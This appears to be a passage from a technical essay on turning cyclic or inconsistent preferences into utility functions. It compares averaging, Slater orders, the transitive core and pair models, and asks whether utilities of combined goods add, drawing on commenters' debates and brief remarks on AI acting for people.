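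Loops were uncommon despite the large curl part. Of 965 triples of teams that had all played one another, 122 (13%) were loops, compared with about 25% if coin tosses had decided the games. The other 843 triples also add to the curl part, because each has a curl of 1 or −1. The fitted scores account for 48% of the squared strength, compared with about 17% for coin tosses, which is good evidence that some teams were better than others.

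The ranking put Oklahoma, which had lost twice, above Texas Christian, which had won every game. Austin explains that Oklahoma's losses counted for less because they were part of loops. The strength of the opponents also matters. When some teams haven't played each other, a team's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of games, plus the average score of its opponents. An undefeated team scores 1 point above its opponents' average, while a team with 11 wins and 2 losses scores only 0.69 above. Oklahoma could therefore rank above Texas Christian only because its opponents had a higher average score.

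Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from the Netflix data, comparing only ratings that the same viewer gave in the same month, because the films' average ratings drifted over the years. The remainder was 30% of the total when they measured strength of preference by the share of viewers who preferred each film, and 77% when they used average differences in stars. They also report 115% for the logarithms of ratios between ratings, which can't be right because the remainder is part of the total. This error casts some doubt on the other two figures.

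They also looked for pairs whose order should not be trusted. For each triple, they divided a third of the curl by the difference between two of the scores, and treated a result above 1 as a warning. Only two results, 3.6 and 4.1, were above 1, and both concerned *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of these two films did change with the measure of strength. But their scores differed by only 0.004, on a scale from about −0.25 to 0.14, so even a small curl would have produced a result above 1.

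The warning is unreliable when all strengths are 1 or −1. In the ten-item example, the scores of items 8 and 9 differ by 0.2, and every triple that contains both has a curl of 1 or −1. The result is 1.67, although the agent always chooses 9 over 8 and neither item is in a loop.

### Preferences as arrows on a map

In 2020 Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed a similar approach for options that vary continuously. They imagined a map where each point is a possible car, with weight on one axis and sportiness on the other. An arrow at each point shows which change the agent would prefer and how strongly. If there is a utility function, it is like the height of the ground, and every arrow points straight uphill with a length equal to the steepness.

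Let P and Q be the horizontal and vertical components of the arrow at the point (x, y). The curl is

∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y,

which measures the net gain from going around a tiny loop, per unit of area. If the arrows are the slopes of a utility function U, then P = ∂U/∂x and Q = ∂U/∂y. Both terms of the curl are then the same second derivative of U, so the curl is zero.

The arrows (−y, x), by contrast, run anticlockwise around the centre of the map and have a curl of 2 everywhere. An agent that follows them once around a circle of radius 1 gains 2π and ends up where it started, so we cannot assign consistent heights to the points on the circle. Aird and Shovelain's example of such a cycle is Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

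They suggested removing the curl and constructing a utility function from what remains, but had not yet tried it. For example, the arrows (1 − y, 1 + x) are the sum of (1, 1) and the rotation (−y, x). Removing the rotation leaves (1, 1), which gives the slopes of the utility function x + y.

Unlike the split for separate options, this one depends on how we treat the edge of the map. The arrows (1, 1) are the slopes of a function, but they also have no sources or drains inside the map, so they could belong to either the utility function or the cyclic remainder. One reader proposed choosing the function whose slopes have the smallest total squared difference from the arrows, as Jiang and colleagues do for separate options. On a bounded map, this gives a unique function, apart from an added constant. The function still depends on which cars the map includes. In the example, it is x + y if the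 map is a disc around the centre, but a different function if the map is a square.

As with separate options, inconsistent strengths can produce a curl even without loops. Suppose the arrow at each point (x, y) is (1 + y², 1 + y²). The arrows all point in the same diagonal direction, so an agent that follows them always increases x + y and never returns to where it started. But the curl is −2y, because the arrows are longer farther from the horizontal axis.

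Another reader pointed out that if the map has a hole, the arrows can have zero curl everywhere without being the slopes of a utility function. The standard example is the rotation (−y, x) divided by x² + y², which is undefined at the centre. Its curl is zero everywhere else, but a trip around the centre gains 2π. This is the continuous version of a harmonic part. The map would have a hole if, for instance, nobody could build a car with certain combinations of weight and sportiness.

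Cyclic preferences are not necessarily a mistake. Someone walking around a lake wants to keep moving along the shore, although this brings them back to where they started. A third reader argued that such preferences are reasonable if they are over states of the world, but inconsistent if they are over whole histories. A utility function over whole walks can describe the walker's preferences, but one over places on the shore cannot.

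### What purchases reveal

Economists call a similar problem integrability. Given what a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income, the problem is to determine whether there is a utility function that these purchases maximise.

The standard test uses the Slutsky matrix, which shows how purchases respond to small price changes when we also adjust the consumer's income so that they can still just afford what they bought before. If xₗ is the amount of good l that the consumer buys, pₖ is the price of good k and w is income, the entry for goods l and k is

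∂xₗ/∂pₖ + xₖ ∂xₗ/∂w.

The second term is the effect of the extra income.

Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Classifying bounded rationality in limited data sets*, use a result that Hurwicz and Uzawa proved in 1971. Under some technical conditions, the purchases maximise a utility function if and only if the matrix has three properties:

- It is symmetric. If an extra dollar on the price of tea makes the consumer buy 0.4 more cups of coffee, an extra dollar on the price of coffee must make them buy 0.4 more cups of tea.
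- Multiplying it by the prices, from either side, gives zero. This fails if, for example, the consumer buys different things when all prices and their income double.
- It is negative semidefinite. In particular, the consumer never buys more of a good because its price has risen, once we have adjusted their income.

Symmetry of the matrix corresponds to zero curl. If the consumer maximises utility, the adjusted purchases are the slopes of a single function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility. The matrix entries are this function's second derivatives, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the matrix is symmetric. Without symmetry, prices and income can follow a path, called a Ville cycle, that returns to its starting point even though the consumer seems to get better off at every step. With only two goods, the second property already makes the matrix symmetric,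 so symmetry can fail on its own only when there are at least three goods.

Symmetry does not require strengths of preference to add up. Purchases show how much of one good a consumer would give up for another, and stretching the utility function without changing how it ranks the options leaves these rates the same. A consumer with a consistent ranking therefore passes the symmetry test exactly. But a consistent ranking of three flavours with equal strengths of preference leaves a cyclic remainder of one ninth, because those strengths do not add up.

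A symmetric Slutsky matrix is not enough for utility maximisation, as Aguiar and Serrano (2022) note in *Slutsky Matrix Symmetry*. The matrix can be symmetric even if a consumer buys more of a good because it has become more expensive.

The length of the loops in a consumer's purchases shows whether negative semidefiniteness or symmetry fails. A loop of two occurs when someone buys one basket although they could have afforded another, and later buys the other although they could have afforded the first. Aguiar and Serrano prove that if the data contain such a loop, no smooth demand function that fits the data has a negative semidefinite matrix. If the data contain loops of three or more baskets but none of two, no such function has a symmetric matrix, provided that at least one comparison in a loop is strict.

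In *Slutsky Matrix Norms and the Size of Bounded Rationality*, Aguiar and Serrano (2014) measured how far a consumer is from maximising utility by the size of the smallest correction that gives the matrix all three properties. The correction splits into one part for each property. Suppose the two entries that pair coffee with tea are 0.5 and 0.3. The closest symmetric matrix has 0.4 in both places, so the correction for symmetry changes each entry by 0.1.

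The size of the correction depends on whether we measure coffee in cups or litres, so Aguiar and Serrano also divide it by the size of the whole matrix or convert it into dollars. They prove that when the correction is small enough, some utility-maximising consumer would buy nearly the same things, but the general proof gives no practical figure for the difference. When they applied the method to data from an existing experiment, failures of symmetry were more common than failures of negative semidefiniteness.

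## Should loops be averaged out, broken at one link, or left alone?

One of Kirchner's readers compared two ways of removing a loop to advice from two rationality coaches. A client prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. One coach tells the client to treat all three flavours as equally good, which is what the Bradley-Terry and Hodge scores do. The other tells the client to reverse one preference and keep the other two. The reader recommended averaging to people who dislike breaking loops arbitrarily, and breaking a link to people who think losing preferences is worse. The client could also keep the loop.

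### Reversing as few choices as possible

A Slater order is a ranking that reverses as few of the agent's pairwise choices as possible. The ice cream loop has three Slater orders, one for each choice we could reverse, and each ranks a different flavour first.

In the ten-item example, the agent always picks the higher number, except that it picks 3 over 7. All three loops share only that choice, so reversing it is the only way to remove them with a single change. This gives the ordinary ranking from 0 to 9, which is the only Slater order. Averaging also puts 7 above 3, but it ties 3 with 4 and 6 with 7.

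The two methods can also disagree about which option is better. If the agent also picks 3 over 8, averaging puts 3 above 4 because 3 has more wins, but the Slater order still runs from 0 to 9, with 4 above 3.

Slater orders are much harder to compute than averages. Finding one amounts to finding a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows we can delete from a diagram to leave no loops. If we delete every arrow that a ranking contradicts, the remaining arrows all point down the ranking, so they can't form a loop. Conversely, if we delete enough arrows to leave no loops, some ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows, so it contradicts at most the ones we deleted. The smallest number of reversals therefore equals the smallest number of deletions.

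Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this problem is NP-hard when some comparisons are missing. This means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options. Proofs that the problem is also NP-hard when every pair has been compared came more than thirty years later.

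One way to prove it is to convert a problem with missing comparisons into one with complete data. We replace each option with a large group of copies. If the agent prefers A to B, every copy of A beats every copy of B. If the agent never compared A and B, we toss a coin for each pair of their copies. Any ranking contradicts about half of the comparisons decided by coin toss, so the best ranking depends only on the original comparisons. A fast method for complete data would therefore solve the problem with missing comparisons too.

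Computing Hodge scores for n options takes about n³ steps, as niplav notes. For 1,000 options that is a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. A standard exact method for finding Slater orders works through every subset of the options, and 1,000 options have about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

This matters less if preferences are only locally non-transitive. Suppose the 1,000 outcomes fall into 100 groups of ten, and the person prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one. niplav proved that reversing as few choices as possible never changes the order of such groups. We can therefore rank each group separately, working through 1,024 subsets for each of the 100 groups.

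### What kind of mistake caused the loop?

If loops come from mistakes, the better method depends on which mistakes people make. Suppose a person has a true ranking and answers each question wrongly 10% of the time, whichever options it involves. In the ten-item example, if the true ranking contradicts k of the 45 answers, the probability of getting all 45 answers is 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁵⁻ᵏ. Each additional contradiction divides this probability by nine, so the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest answers, which is the Slater order.

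If mistakes are more common between similar options, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of 3 over 7 is also evidence that the two are close. The most likely scores then rank the items by number of wins. People do make more mistakes when options are close, which favours averaging for ordinary errors of judgement. A slip of the finger on a questionnaire is equally likely for any pair, so errors of that kind favour the Slater order.

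Asking each question several times makes breaking a loop less arbitrary. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a measure for this in 2015, the swaps index. For each choice, we count how many of the available options a ranking places above the one the person chose, then add up these counts to get the ranking's total. The index is the lowest total across all rankings. If the person picks mint from all three flavours, that choice adds 2 to the total for the ranking vanilla, chocolate, mint. With only two options, each contradicted choice adds 1, so if we ask about each pair once, the ranking with the lowest total is a Slater order.

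Suppose we ask a person about each pair of flavours 20 times. They choose vanilla over chocolate 18 times, chocolate over mint 15 times, and mint over vanilla 12 times. Breaking the loop at its weakest link, mint over vanilla, gives the ranking vanilla, chocolate, mint. This ranking contradicts 2 + 5 + 12 = 19 of the 60 choices, fewer than any other ranking. Averaging also puts vanilla first, with 26 wins, but chocolate and mint tie at 17 wins each, although the person chose chocolate over mint three quarters of the time.

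### niplav's comparison

niplav judged both methods by several criteria and found no clear winner. To allow for missing comparisons and ties, niplav counted how many arrows each repair adds or deletes. Reversing a choice takes two edits, and filling in a missing comparison takes one. If the person has compared every pair and there are no ties, the repairs with the fewest edits are exactly the Slater orders.

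One criterion is that a repair should leave consistent preferences alone. Editing meets this criterion because a consistent ranking needs no edits. niplav argued that averaging meets it too, because the fitted scores reproduce a consistent ranking with zero error. The error is not zero when every preference has strength 1, because even a consistent ranking of three flavours then leaves a cyclic remainder. But averaging still meets the criterion, since the options in a consistent ranking all have different numbers of wins and the scores put them in the right order.

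Another criterion is that a method should give only one best repair. Averaging always does, if we accept ties. Editing can give as many as n! best repairs, and niplav showed this using the case of a person who has compared none of the options. Every ranking of n options then requires adding n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so all n! rankings are equally good, which means 3,628,800 best repairs for ten options.

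niplav's counts for all possible diagrams of up to five options imply that the share with a single best repair falls as options are added, from 50% for two options to 28% for three, 16% for four and 10% for five. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft by niplav, gave an average of 3.39 best repairs for four options, but a direct count gives 4.91.

Most of this ambiguity comes from missing comparisons and ties, not from loops. If the person has compared every pair of three or four options and has no ties, there is a single best repair in 75% of cases. But local loops can still produce many repairs. If 30 options form ten separate loops of three, stacked one above another, each loop can be broken at any one of its three links, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 Slater orders. Averaging gives a single ranking with ten three-way ties.

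niplav also asked how much of a person's consistent thinking survives. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, and we would want the repair to keep the consistent parts. Neither method guarantees this. In the ten-item example, the agent's preferences among items 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 are perfectly consistent, with 3 above 7, yet both methods reverse that pair.

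On average, editing kept more of these consistent parts than averaging did, even though niplav counted a tie as keeping a preference. niplav tested every diagram of up to five options and a small sample with six or seven. With each method, some diagrams lost all their consistent parts.

A method that keeps every consistent part of the preferences in at least one of its repaired rankings must sometimes produce an enormous number of rankings. niplav proved this with stacked loops of three links. Any ranking must reverse at least one link in each loop, so it keeps at most two of the three. With ten loops, there are 3¹⁰ ways to pick one link from each, and each selection is consistent. A single ranking agrees with at most 2¹⁰ of these selections, so covering them all takes at least 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, which rounds up to 58 rankings. With 100 loops, it takes at least 4 × 10¹⁷.

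### Keeping only the uncontested preferences

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposed a rule that never reverses a preference but may leave some pairs undecided. It ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option z:

- if the person likes z at least as much as x, they also like z at least as much as y;
- if they like y at least as much as z, they also like x at least as much as z.

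If there are no ties, the transitive core drops every preference that is part of a loop of three. Suppose the ice cream eater prefers strawberry to the three looped flavours. The transitive core keeps strawberry at the top and leaves the other three unranked against each other.

The transitive core can also find preferences that the person didn't express. In the earlier example, someone ignores differences of up to 5, so they prefer an option worth 8 to one worth 0 but are indifferent between either of these and one worth 4. The transitive core ranks 4 above 0 because the person likes 4 as much as 8 but likes 0 less than 8. Comparing both 8 and 4 with 0 likewise puts 8 above 4. Nishimura proved that the transitive core recovers the full order of the person's utilities whenever the options vary continuously and span more than twice the threshold.

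Nishimura showed that the transitive core is the only rule that meets six requirements. A preference should appear in the result only if the person expressed it at least weakly, and it should always appear if it isn't part of any loop. Relabelling the options should make no difference, and reversing every preference should reverse the result. If the rule keeps a preference given a large set of comparisons, it should also keep it given any smaller set that includes both options. If it keeps a preference when checked against each third option separately, it should also keep it when checked against all of them together.

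For the agent that picks 3 over 7, the three methods treat the 45 preferences as follows:

| Method | Kept | Reversed | Made into ties | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slater order | 44 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging | 42 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Transitive core | 38 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The seven undecided pairs are 3 with 7, and each of those two items with 4, 5 and 6. The transitive core leaves more pairs undecided when the odd choice involves items that are further apart. If the agent picks 0 over 9 instead, the core keeps the order of items 1 to 8 but leaves 17 pairs undecided. It no longer places 9 above anything, although the agent picks 9 over eight of the nine other items.

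When every pair has been compared and there are no ties, neither of the other methods contradicts the transitive core. If x beats y and the two are not in a loop of three, then x also beats everything y beats. So x has more wins, and averaging ranks it higher. A Slater order must also put x higher, because if y were higher, swapping the two would reduce the number of reversals. The two coaches can therefore disagree only about pairs in a loop of three.

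The transitive core needs a comparison of every pair of outcomes. Nishimura notes that no rule meets all six requirements when comparisons are missing. Comparing every pair of Kirchner's 1,000 outcomes would take nearly 60 times as many questions as sorting them. Nishimura also assumes that the person has a true, consistent ranking and that loops come from mistakes in choosing.

### The case against repair

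The reader who doubted Kirchner's approach found it "kind of scary" to approximate highly inconsistent preferences with a utility function, and suggested that an AI could point out the inconsistencies and ask the person to resolve them. Kirchner agreed that this was a problem. He mentioned coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but added that nobody can readily compute it.

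A reader of niplav's draft similarly argued that people's preferences about their own preferences should influence the repair. For example, someone might mind giving up an existing preference more than gaining a new one, so we could penalize deleting an arrow more than adding one.

Asking the person has clear advantages when they think their preferences should be transitive, as nearly all of Tversky's participants did. In the ten-item example, a single question about 3 and 7 could remove all three loops, and the person would decide which preference to give up. But the questioner has to find the loops first, and a sorting method that infers most comparisons will miss many loops.

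Asking the person also won't help if they stand by every preference in the loop. In Baumann's example, Fred can explain each of his preferences among pizza, spaghetti and saltimbocca, even though they form a loop. Averaging them would treat him as indifferent between lunches he isn't indifferent between, and breaking the loop would dismiss one of his reasons.

Someone ordering lunch for Fred still has to choose a dish, and whichever they choose, he would rather have one of the others. They could choose at random or take the first dish on the menu, but neither obviously respects his preferences more than averaging does. The case for leaving the loop alone is therefore stronger when describing Fred's preferences than when acting on his behalf.

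One answer is to act only on preferences that aren't in dispute. A reader of Aird and Shovelain's post imagined a powerful AI refereeing a whole society, where majority votes can form loops even if every voter is consistent. The referee makes any change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. It blocks other changes from A to B only if a majority prefers A to B and that preference isn't part of a three-option loop, in which majorities also prefer B to C and C to A. The transitive core applies the same test when there are no ties. Where the test fails, the referee lets people decide for themselves.

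Other readers raised two objections. If the referee finds $100, giving it to either Alice or Bob would be an improvement, so the referee needs some way to weigh their interests. A consistent ranking could also achieve any acceptable outcome that the referee could, by placing that outcome at the top. The referee's defender replied that this assumes we have the right ranking. A powerful AI that maximises a mistaken ranking might do far more damage than one that often declines to act. This is a reason to leave some decisions to people, but it applies to any utility function we might get wrong, whether or not the preferences behind it contained loops.

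### Models that keep the loops

A model can also represent loops without repairing them. In 1974 the economist Wayne Shafer replaced the difference between two utilities, u(x) − u(y), with a function of both options, V(x, y). The person chooses x if V(x, y) is positive, and V(y, x) = −V(x, y), so the order in which we name the options doesn't matter. Utility functions are the special case in which V is a difference of utilities. The additive difference model and regret theory also fit this form.

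This freedom means the model must learn a number for every pair of options instead of one for every option. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the amount to learn by estimating V from descriptions of the options, so that similar pairs get similar scores. The logistic function then converts each pair's score into the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

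In simulations with 30 competitors, Chau and colleagues first let a single utility function decide every contest. When few contests were available, an ordinary utility model predicted new ones better than the pair model. They then gave the competitors hidden types and let the utility function depend on both competitors' types, which produced loops. The utility model's accuracy fell sharply, while the pair model's stayed fairly stable.

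They also tested the models on four sets of real data. They trained each model on 70% of the comparisons, predicted the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits:

| Data | Pair model | Flexible utility model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Contests between flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football games | 59% | 51% | 65% |
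| Citations between papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Chau and colleagues concluded that inconsistent preferences are common in real data, because the pair model beat the flexible utility model on all four datasets, though not significantly on lizards. This conclusion is too strong, because the linear model, which can't represent loops, did best on football and came much closer to the pair model on chameleons than the flexible utility model did. The linear model is a logistic regression trained on every pair in both orders, so its weights for the two competitors must be equal and opposite, which makes it equivalent to a utility function.

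The citations are even weaker evidence. Papers almost always cite earlier papers, so ranking them by date would explain nearly every citation without any loops. The pair model must have done better on the citations for some other reason, perhaps because it made better use of the papers' descriptions. Also, none of the four data sets records what a person prefers.

A model that keeps loops still needs a rule for choosing among the options in a loop. Shafer showed that a consumer with looped preferences has a best choice within any budget if the preferences are continuous and the consumer likes mixtures of goods. The three ice cream flavours can't be mixed, but the choice among them can be made by lottery. In the 1980s, Peter Fishburn developed a theory that scores one lottery against another by averaging V over their possible outcomes. With finitely many options, some lottery is always unbeaten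 by any other. If the three preferences in the ice cream loop are equally strong, that lottery gives each flavour a one-third chance.

The result is stranger when the preferences differ in strength. Suppose a person chose vanilla over chocolate 18 times out of 20, chocolate over mint 15 times and mint over vanilla 12 times. For each pair, let V be the share of choices an option won minus the share it lost. The unbeaten lottery then gives mint a 53% chance, vanilla 33% and chocolate 13%. Mint gets the highest chance because it is the only flavour that beats vanilla, which beats chocolate easily. Yet breaking the loop at its weakest link puts mint last, and averaging puts it in a tie for last.

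## Is the utility of vanilla and chocolate together the sum of the two?

The VNM axioms don't require the utility of vanilla and chocolate together to be the sum of their separate utilities, and for many people it is probably less than the sum. Kirchner needed some rule for combining utilities in the first step of his recipe. If utilities add, 20 numbers are enough to calculate the utility of every combination of 20 ice cream flavours. If they don't, each of the more than a million combinations may need its own number.

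Kirchner borrowed the idea of a basis from linear algebra, where it means a set of vectors that we can scale and add to make every other vector in exactly one way. Every vector space has a basis, so he thought outcomes must have one too. But this follows only if outcomes form a vector space, in which we can add any two of them and multiply any of them by any number. It is hard to say, for example, what minus one mushroom risotto would be. Kaarel, the commenter who raised the examples of ice cream and the two rationality coaches, doubted that outcomes have this structure, and that utilities would add and scale in the same way if they did.

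### Half a chance of twice as much

Kirchner replied that linearity should follow from the definition of utility. Let A be an outcome, 2A twice as much of it, and 0 nothing, with a utility of zero. He argued, in a sketch he called hand-wavy, that

u(A) = u(0.5 × 2A + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5 u(2A) + 0.5 u(0) = 0.5 u(2A).

(He wrote 0 × u(0) in the third expression, which makes no difference when u(0) is zero.)

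Suppose A is one scoop of vanilla. At the first equals sign, 0.5 is a quantity, since half of two scoops is one scoop. At the second, it is a probability, because the VNM theorem only allows us to average over chances. The argument therefore equates one scoop for certain with a coin toss between two scoops and none. The theorem gives the coin toss a utility of 0.5 u(2A), but it doesn't determine how the coin toss compares with the certain scoop. If one scoop has a utility of 6 and two have a utility of 9, the coin toss has a utility of 4.5, and the person would rather have the certain scoop.

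The same argument, applied to money, would wrongly imply that anyone who buys insurance for more than the average loss violates the axioms. Suppose a homeowner has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and can insure against it for $1,500. The average loss is $1,000, so a homeowner whose utility was proportional to money would refuse. But a homeowner can satisfy all four axioms and still buy the insurance, as long as losing $100,000 is more than 100 times as bad as losing $1,500.

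To get from doubling one flavour to combining two, we have to make the same mistake again. With V for a scoop of vanilla and C for a scoop of chocolate, the argument would be

u(V + C) = u(0.5 × 2V + 0.5 × 2C) = 0.5 u(2V) + 0.5 u(2C) = u(V) + u(C).

This step replaces a cone containing both flavours with a coin toss between two scoops of vanilla and two of chocolate, which never yields both flavours. Without it, utilities need not add even if doubling an outcome always doubles its utility. For example, if someone's utility is the number of complete pairs of shoes they own, doubling any collection doubles its utility, but a left shoe and a right shoe each have a utility of 0 alone and a combined utility of 1.

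Kaarel argued that utility is linear in lotteries, not in possibilities. The outcomes themselves, each taken with certainty, form a basis for lotteries, because every lottery is a mixture of them. But this basis contains every outcome, so it doesn't shorten the list of outcomes. Kaarel added that in the theorem's notation, 2A could only mean a lottery that yields A with a probability of 2. Even if we allowed such probabilities, this lottery would not be a life with twice as much ice cream.

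Lotteries and combinations behave differently because a lottery yields only one of its outcomes. If the coin lands heads and the person gets vanilla, the chocolate they would have got on tails can't affect how much they enjoy the vanilla. This is why the independence axiom is plausible. In a combination, the person gets both parts, and each can make the other better or worse.

### Where to put the zero

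As with the holidays, whether the utilities add up also depends on where we put the zero. Suppose a person has these VNM utilities:

| Bundle | Utility | Minus 3 | Doubled, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3 | 10 |
| Chocolate | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Vanilla | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Both | 8 | 5 | 26 |

On the first scale, the utilities of the two flavours add up to 11, but the utility of having both is only 8. On the second, they add up to 5, which is also the utility of having both. For any two flavours, there is one such shift that makes the sum equal the utility of having both.

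The natural choice of zero is having neither flavour, which is easy to overlook because Kaarel's example is about whole lives. If the rest of someone's life is worth 100, a life with vanilla is worth 106 and a life with chocolate 105. These add up to 211, which counts the rest of the life twice, while a life with both flavours is worth 108.

We can avoid choosing a zero by calculating the interaction term,

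u(both) − u(vanilla) − u(chocolate) + u(neither),

which is 8 − 6 − 5 + 0 = −3 for this person. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect it, because two of the four utilities have a plus sign and two have a minus sign. On the third scale, it is 26 − 22 − 20 + 10 = −6. Its size has doubled along with the unit, but its sign is the same, as it would be on any VNM scale for this person.

The interaction term is zero exactly when each flavour adds the same utility whether or not the person has the other. Here, vanilla raises utility by 6 if the person has neither flavour, but by only 3 if they already have chocolate. Having chocolate halves the value of adding vanilla, and this ratio is the same on every utility scale.

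A ranking of the four bundles would not be enough to calculate the interaction term. This person ranks vanilla and chocolate together above vanilla alone, vanilla alone above chocolate alone, and chocolate alone above neither. Utilities of 11, 6, 5 and 0 give the same ranking, but their interaction term is zero because 6 + 5 = 11.

Kirchner's method of fitting scores to choices would not reveal the interaction either. The interaction term is the gap between "both" and "vanilla" minus the gap between "chocolate" and "neither". In this ranking, those are the top and bottom gaps on the scale. If we fit a table of scores to consistent choices between the four bundles, starting with all scores equal and asking about every pair equally often, the two gaps grow at the same rate by symmetry, so the interaction term stays zero however long we train. The scores would add even for someone who hated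 mixing flavours, as long as they ranked the bundles in this order.

### A test with two coin tosses

Lotteries can reveal the sign of the interaction term with a single question. We offer the person a choice between two tosses of a fair coin:

- The first yields both flavours on heads and neither on tails.
- The second yields vanilla on heads and chocolate on tails.

Both gambles give a 50% chance of vanilla and a 50% chance of chocolate, and they differ only in whether the flavours come together. For the person in the table, the first has an average utility of (8 + 0)/2 = 4 and the second (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, so they prefer the second. The first average minus the second is always half the interaction term, so someone whose utilities add is indifferent, and someone who prefers the first has a positive interaction term.

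We can measure the interaction by raising the chance of getting both flavours in the first gamble until the person is indifferent between the two gambles. This happens at a chance of 5.5/8, or about 69%. If neither flavour has utility 0 and both together have utility 1, the interaction term is 1 minus twice this chance, or −0.375, which is the earlier −3 divided by 8.

The interaction term can be negative even if the flavours taste good together. If we replace them with two $100 notes, the first gamble yields $200 or nothing, while the second yields $100 whichever way the coin lands. Many people would take the certain $100, because the second note is worth less to someone who already has the first.

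The test also assumes that the person satisfies the independence axiom, which many people violate when one option involves a sure thing. The second gamble guarantees some ice cream, and a person might choose it for that reason alone. We could check by offering only a 10% chance of playing whichever gamble they choose, and otherwise no ice cream. Independence requires the same choice as before. If the person switches, we can't take their first answer as a measure of how the two flavours interact.

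### Can a different description make utility linear?

Kirchner agreed that the utility of both flavours should differ from the sum, but he thought he could keep linearity by applying the utility function to semantic embeddings of the outcomes. A semantic embedding turns words or sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) that reflect some of their meaning. For example, in word2vec, a program that learns such vectors from text, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Kirchner hoped for an embedding in which the vectors for vanilla and chocolate add up to something comparable to having both, so that utility could be linear. He said he was very unsure about this.

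Kaarel replied that the utility of an outcome's vector is supposed to be the utility of the outcome. If the vectors add and utility is linear in them, the utilities must add too. These three claims therefore can't all be true:

- Utility is linear in the vectors.
- The vector for both flavours is the sum of the vectors for each.
- The utility of both flavours differs from the sum of the utilities of each.

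Since Kirchner accepted the third claim, he could keep the first only by giving up the second. One way to do this is to give each vector a third number, which is 1 only when the person has both flavours. Vanilla is then (1, 0, 0), chocolate is (0, 1, 0), and both is (1, 1, 1). If the weights for the three numbers are 6, 5 and −3, the utility of both is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, as it should be.

Any utility function becomes linear if we give each possible combination its own coordinate, which is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, and use the combination's utility as the weight. Kirchner represented the items in his experiment this way. But 20 flavours, which would need only 20 weights if their utilities added, then need 1,048,575, one for every combination of at least one flavour. Asking one five-second question about each combination would take about two months without a break, and no answer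 would help us predict another.

At the opposite extreme, each outcome's vector could be a single number, the person's utility for that outcome. Utility would again be linear, and we would need only one weight, but we would have to know every utility before we could construct the embedding. It is therefore easy to make utility linear, but hard to do so with short vectors that we can construct without already knowing the utilities.

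Kaarel saw no reason to expect this of existing embeddings of natural language or programming languages. One reason for doubt is that people can mean the same thing by "vanilla and chocolate" even if some love the mixture and others can't stand it. An embedding based on meaning would use the same vectors for everyone, so their different tastes would have to be in the weights. This works only if the vectors include a coordinate for the mixture, like the third number above. The embedding would need enough such coordinates to cover any interaction a person might care about.

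We could instead build the embedding from preference data, but Kaarel thought that with enough data about a person to do this, we could probably infer their utility function directly. A more promising suggestion was to learn the embedding from many other people's preferences, then adjust the weights to fit the new person. If ten coordinates were enough to describe how people differ in taste, we would need only ten weights for each new person. This would work less well for someone with unusual tastes. Kaarel liked the idea but wondered whether it had strayed too far from the original problem.

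Kaarel had also suggested doing without a basis by finding the utilities of a random selection of outcomes, then training a regression or a neural network to predict the rest from their descriptions. The elementary outcomes would then be just training data, and utilities would not have to add. The model would still need some assumption about how combinations relate to their parts, since it would be trained on only a few combinations.

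### Correcting the sum

A less drastic approach is to start with the sum and add corrections. Let a₁ be the utility that flavour 1 adds to having nothing, a₁₂ the interaction term for flavours 1 and 2, and so on. The utility of three flavours together is then

u(1, 2, 3) = u(none) + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₁₂₃.

The last term is whatever remains after subtracting all the others. We can continue the same way for four or more flavours, so this expansion works for every utility function, with exactly one term for each combination.

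Suppose the person in the table also likes mint, which has a utility of 4. Vanilla and mint together have a utility of 9, so their interaction term is −1. Chocolate and mint go well together and have a utility of 10, so their interaction term is +1. The single terms for all three flavours sum to 15, and adding the three pair terms gives 15 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 12. If the person's utility for all three is 10, the triple term is 10 − 12 = −2.

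The full expansion needs as many numbers as there are combinations, so it saves work only if we can leave out the larger terms. For 20 flavours, the savings are considerable:

| Largest combination with its own term | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| One flavour | 20 |
| Two flavours | 210 |
| Three flavours | 1,350 |
| Four flavours | 6,195 |
| All 20 flavours | 1,048,575 |

Counting only individual flavours and pairwise interactions is exact if nobody ever gets more than two flavours at once. It is also reasonable when the value of a larger combination depends on its individual parts and pairs. For example, the success of a dinner party may depend mostly on how much each guest adds and how well each pair of guests gets along.

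A model that adds only single and pair terms fails badly when the parts are useful only as a complete set. Suppose flour, eggs and sugar make a cake worth 10, but any one or two of them are worth nothing. All the single and pair terms are then zero, so the model predicts that the three ingredients together are worth nothing. The model also fails when the parts can replace one another. If someone has three keys to the same door and needs only one, each single term is 1 and each pair term is −1. The model then predicts a utility of 3 − 3 = 0 for all three keys, when the correct value is 1.

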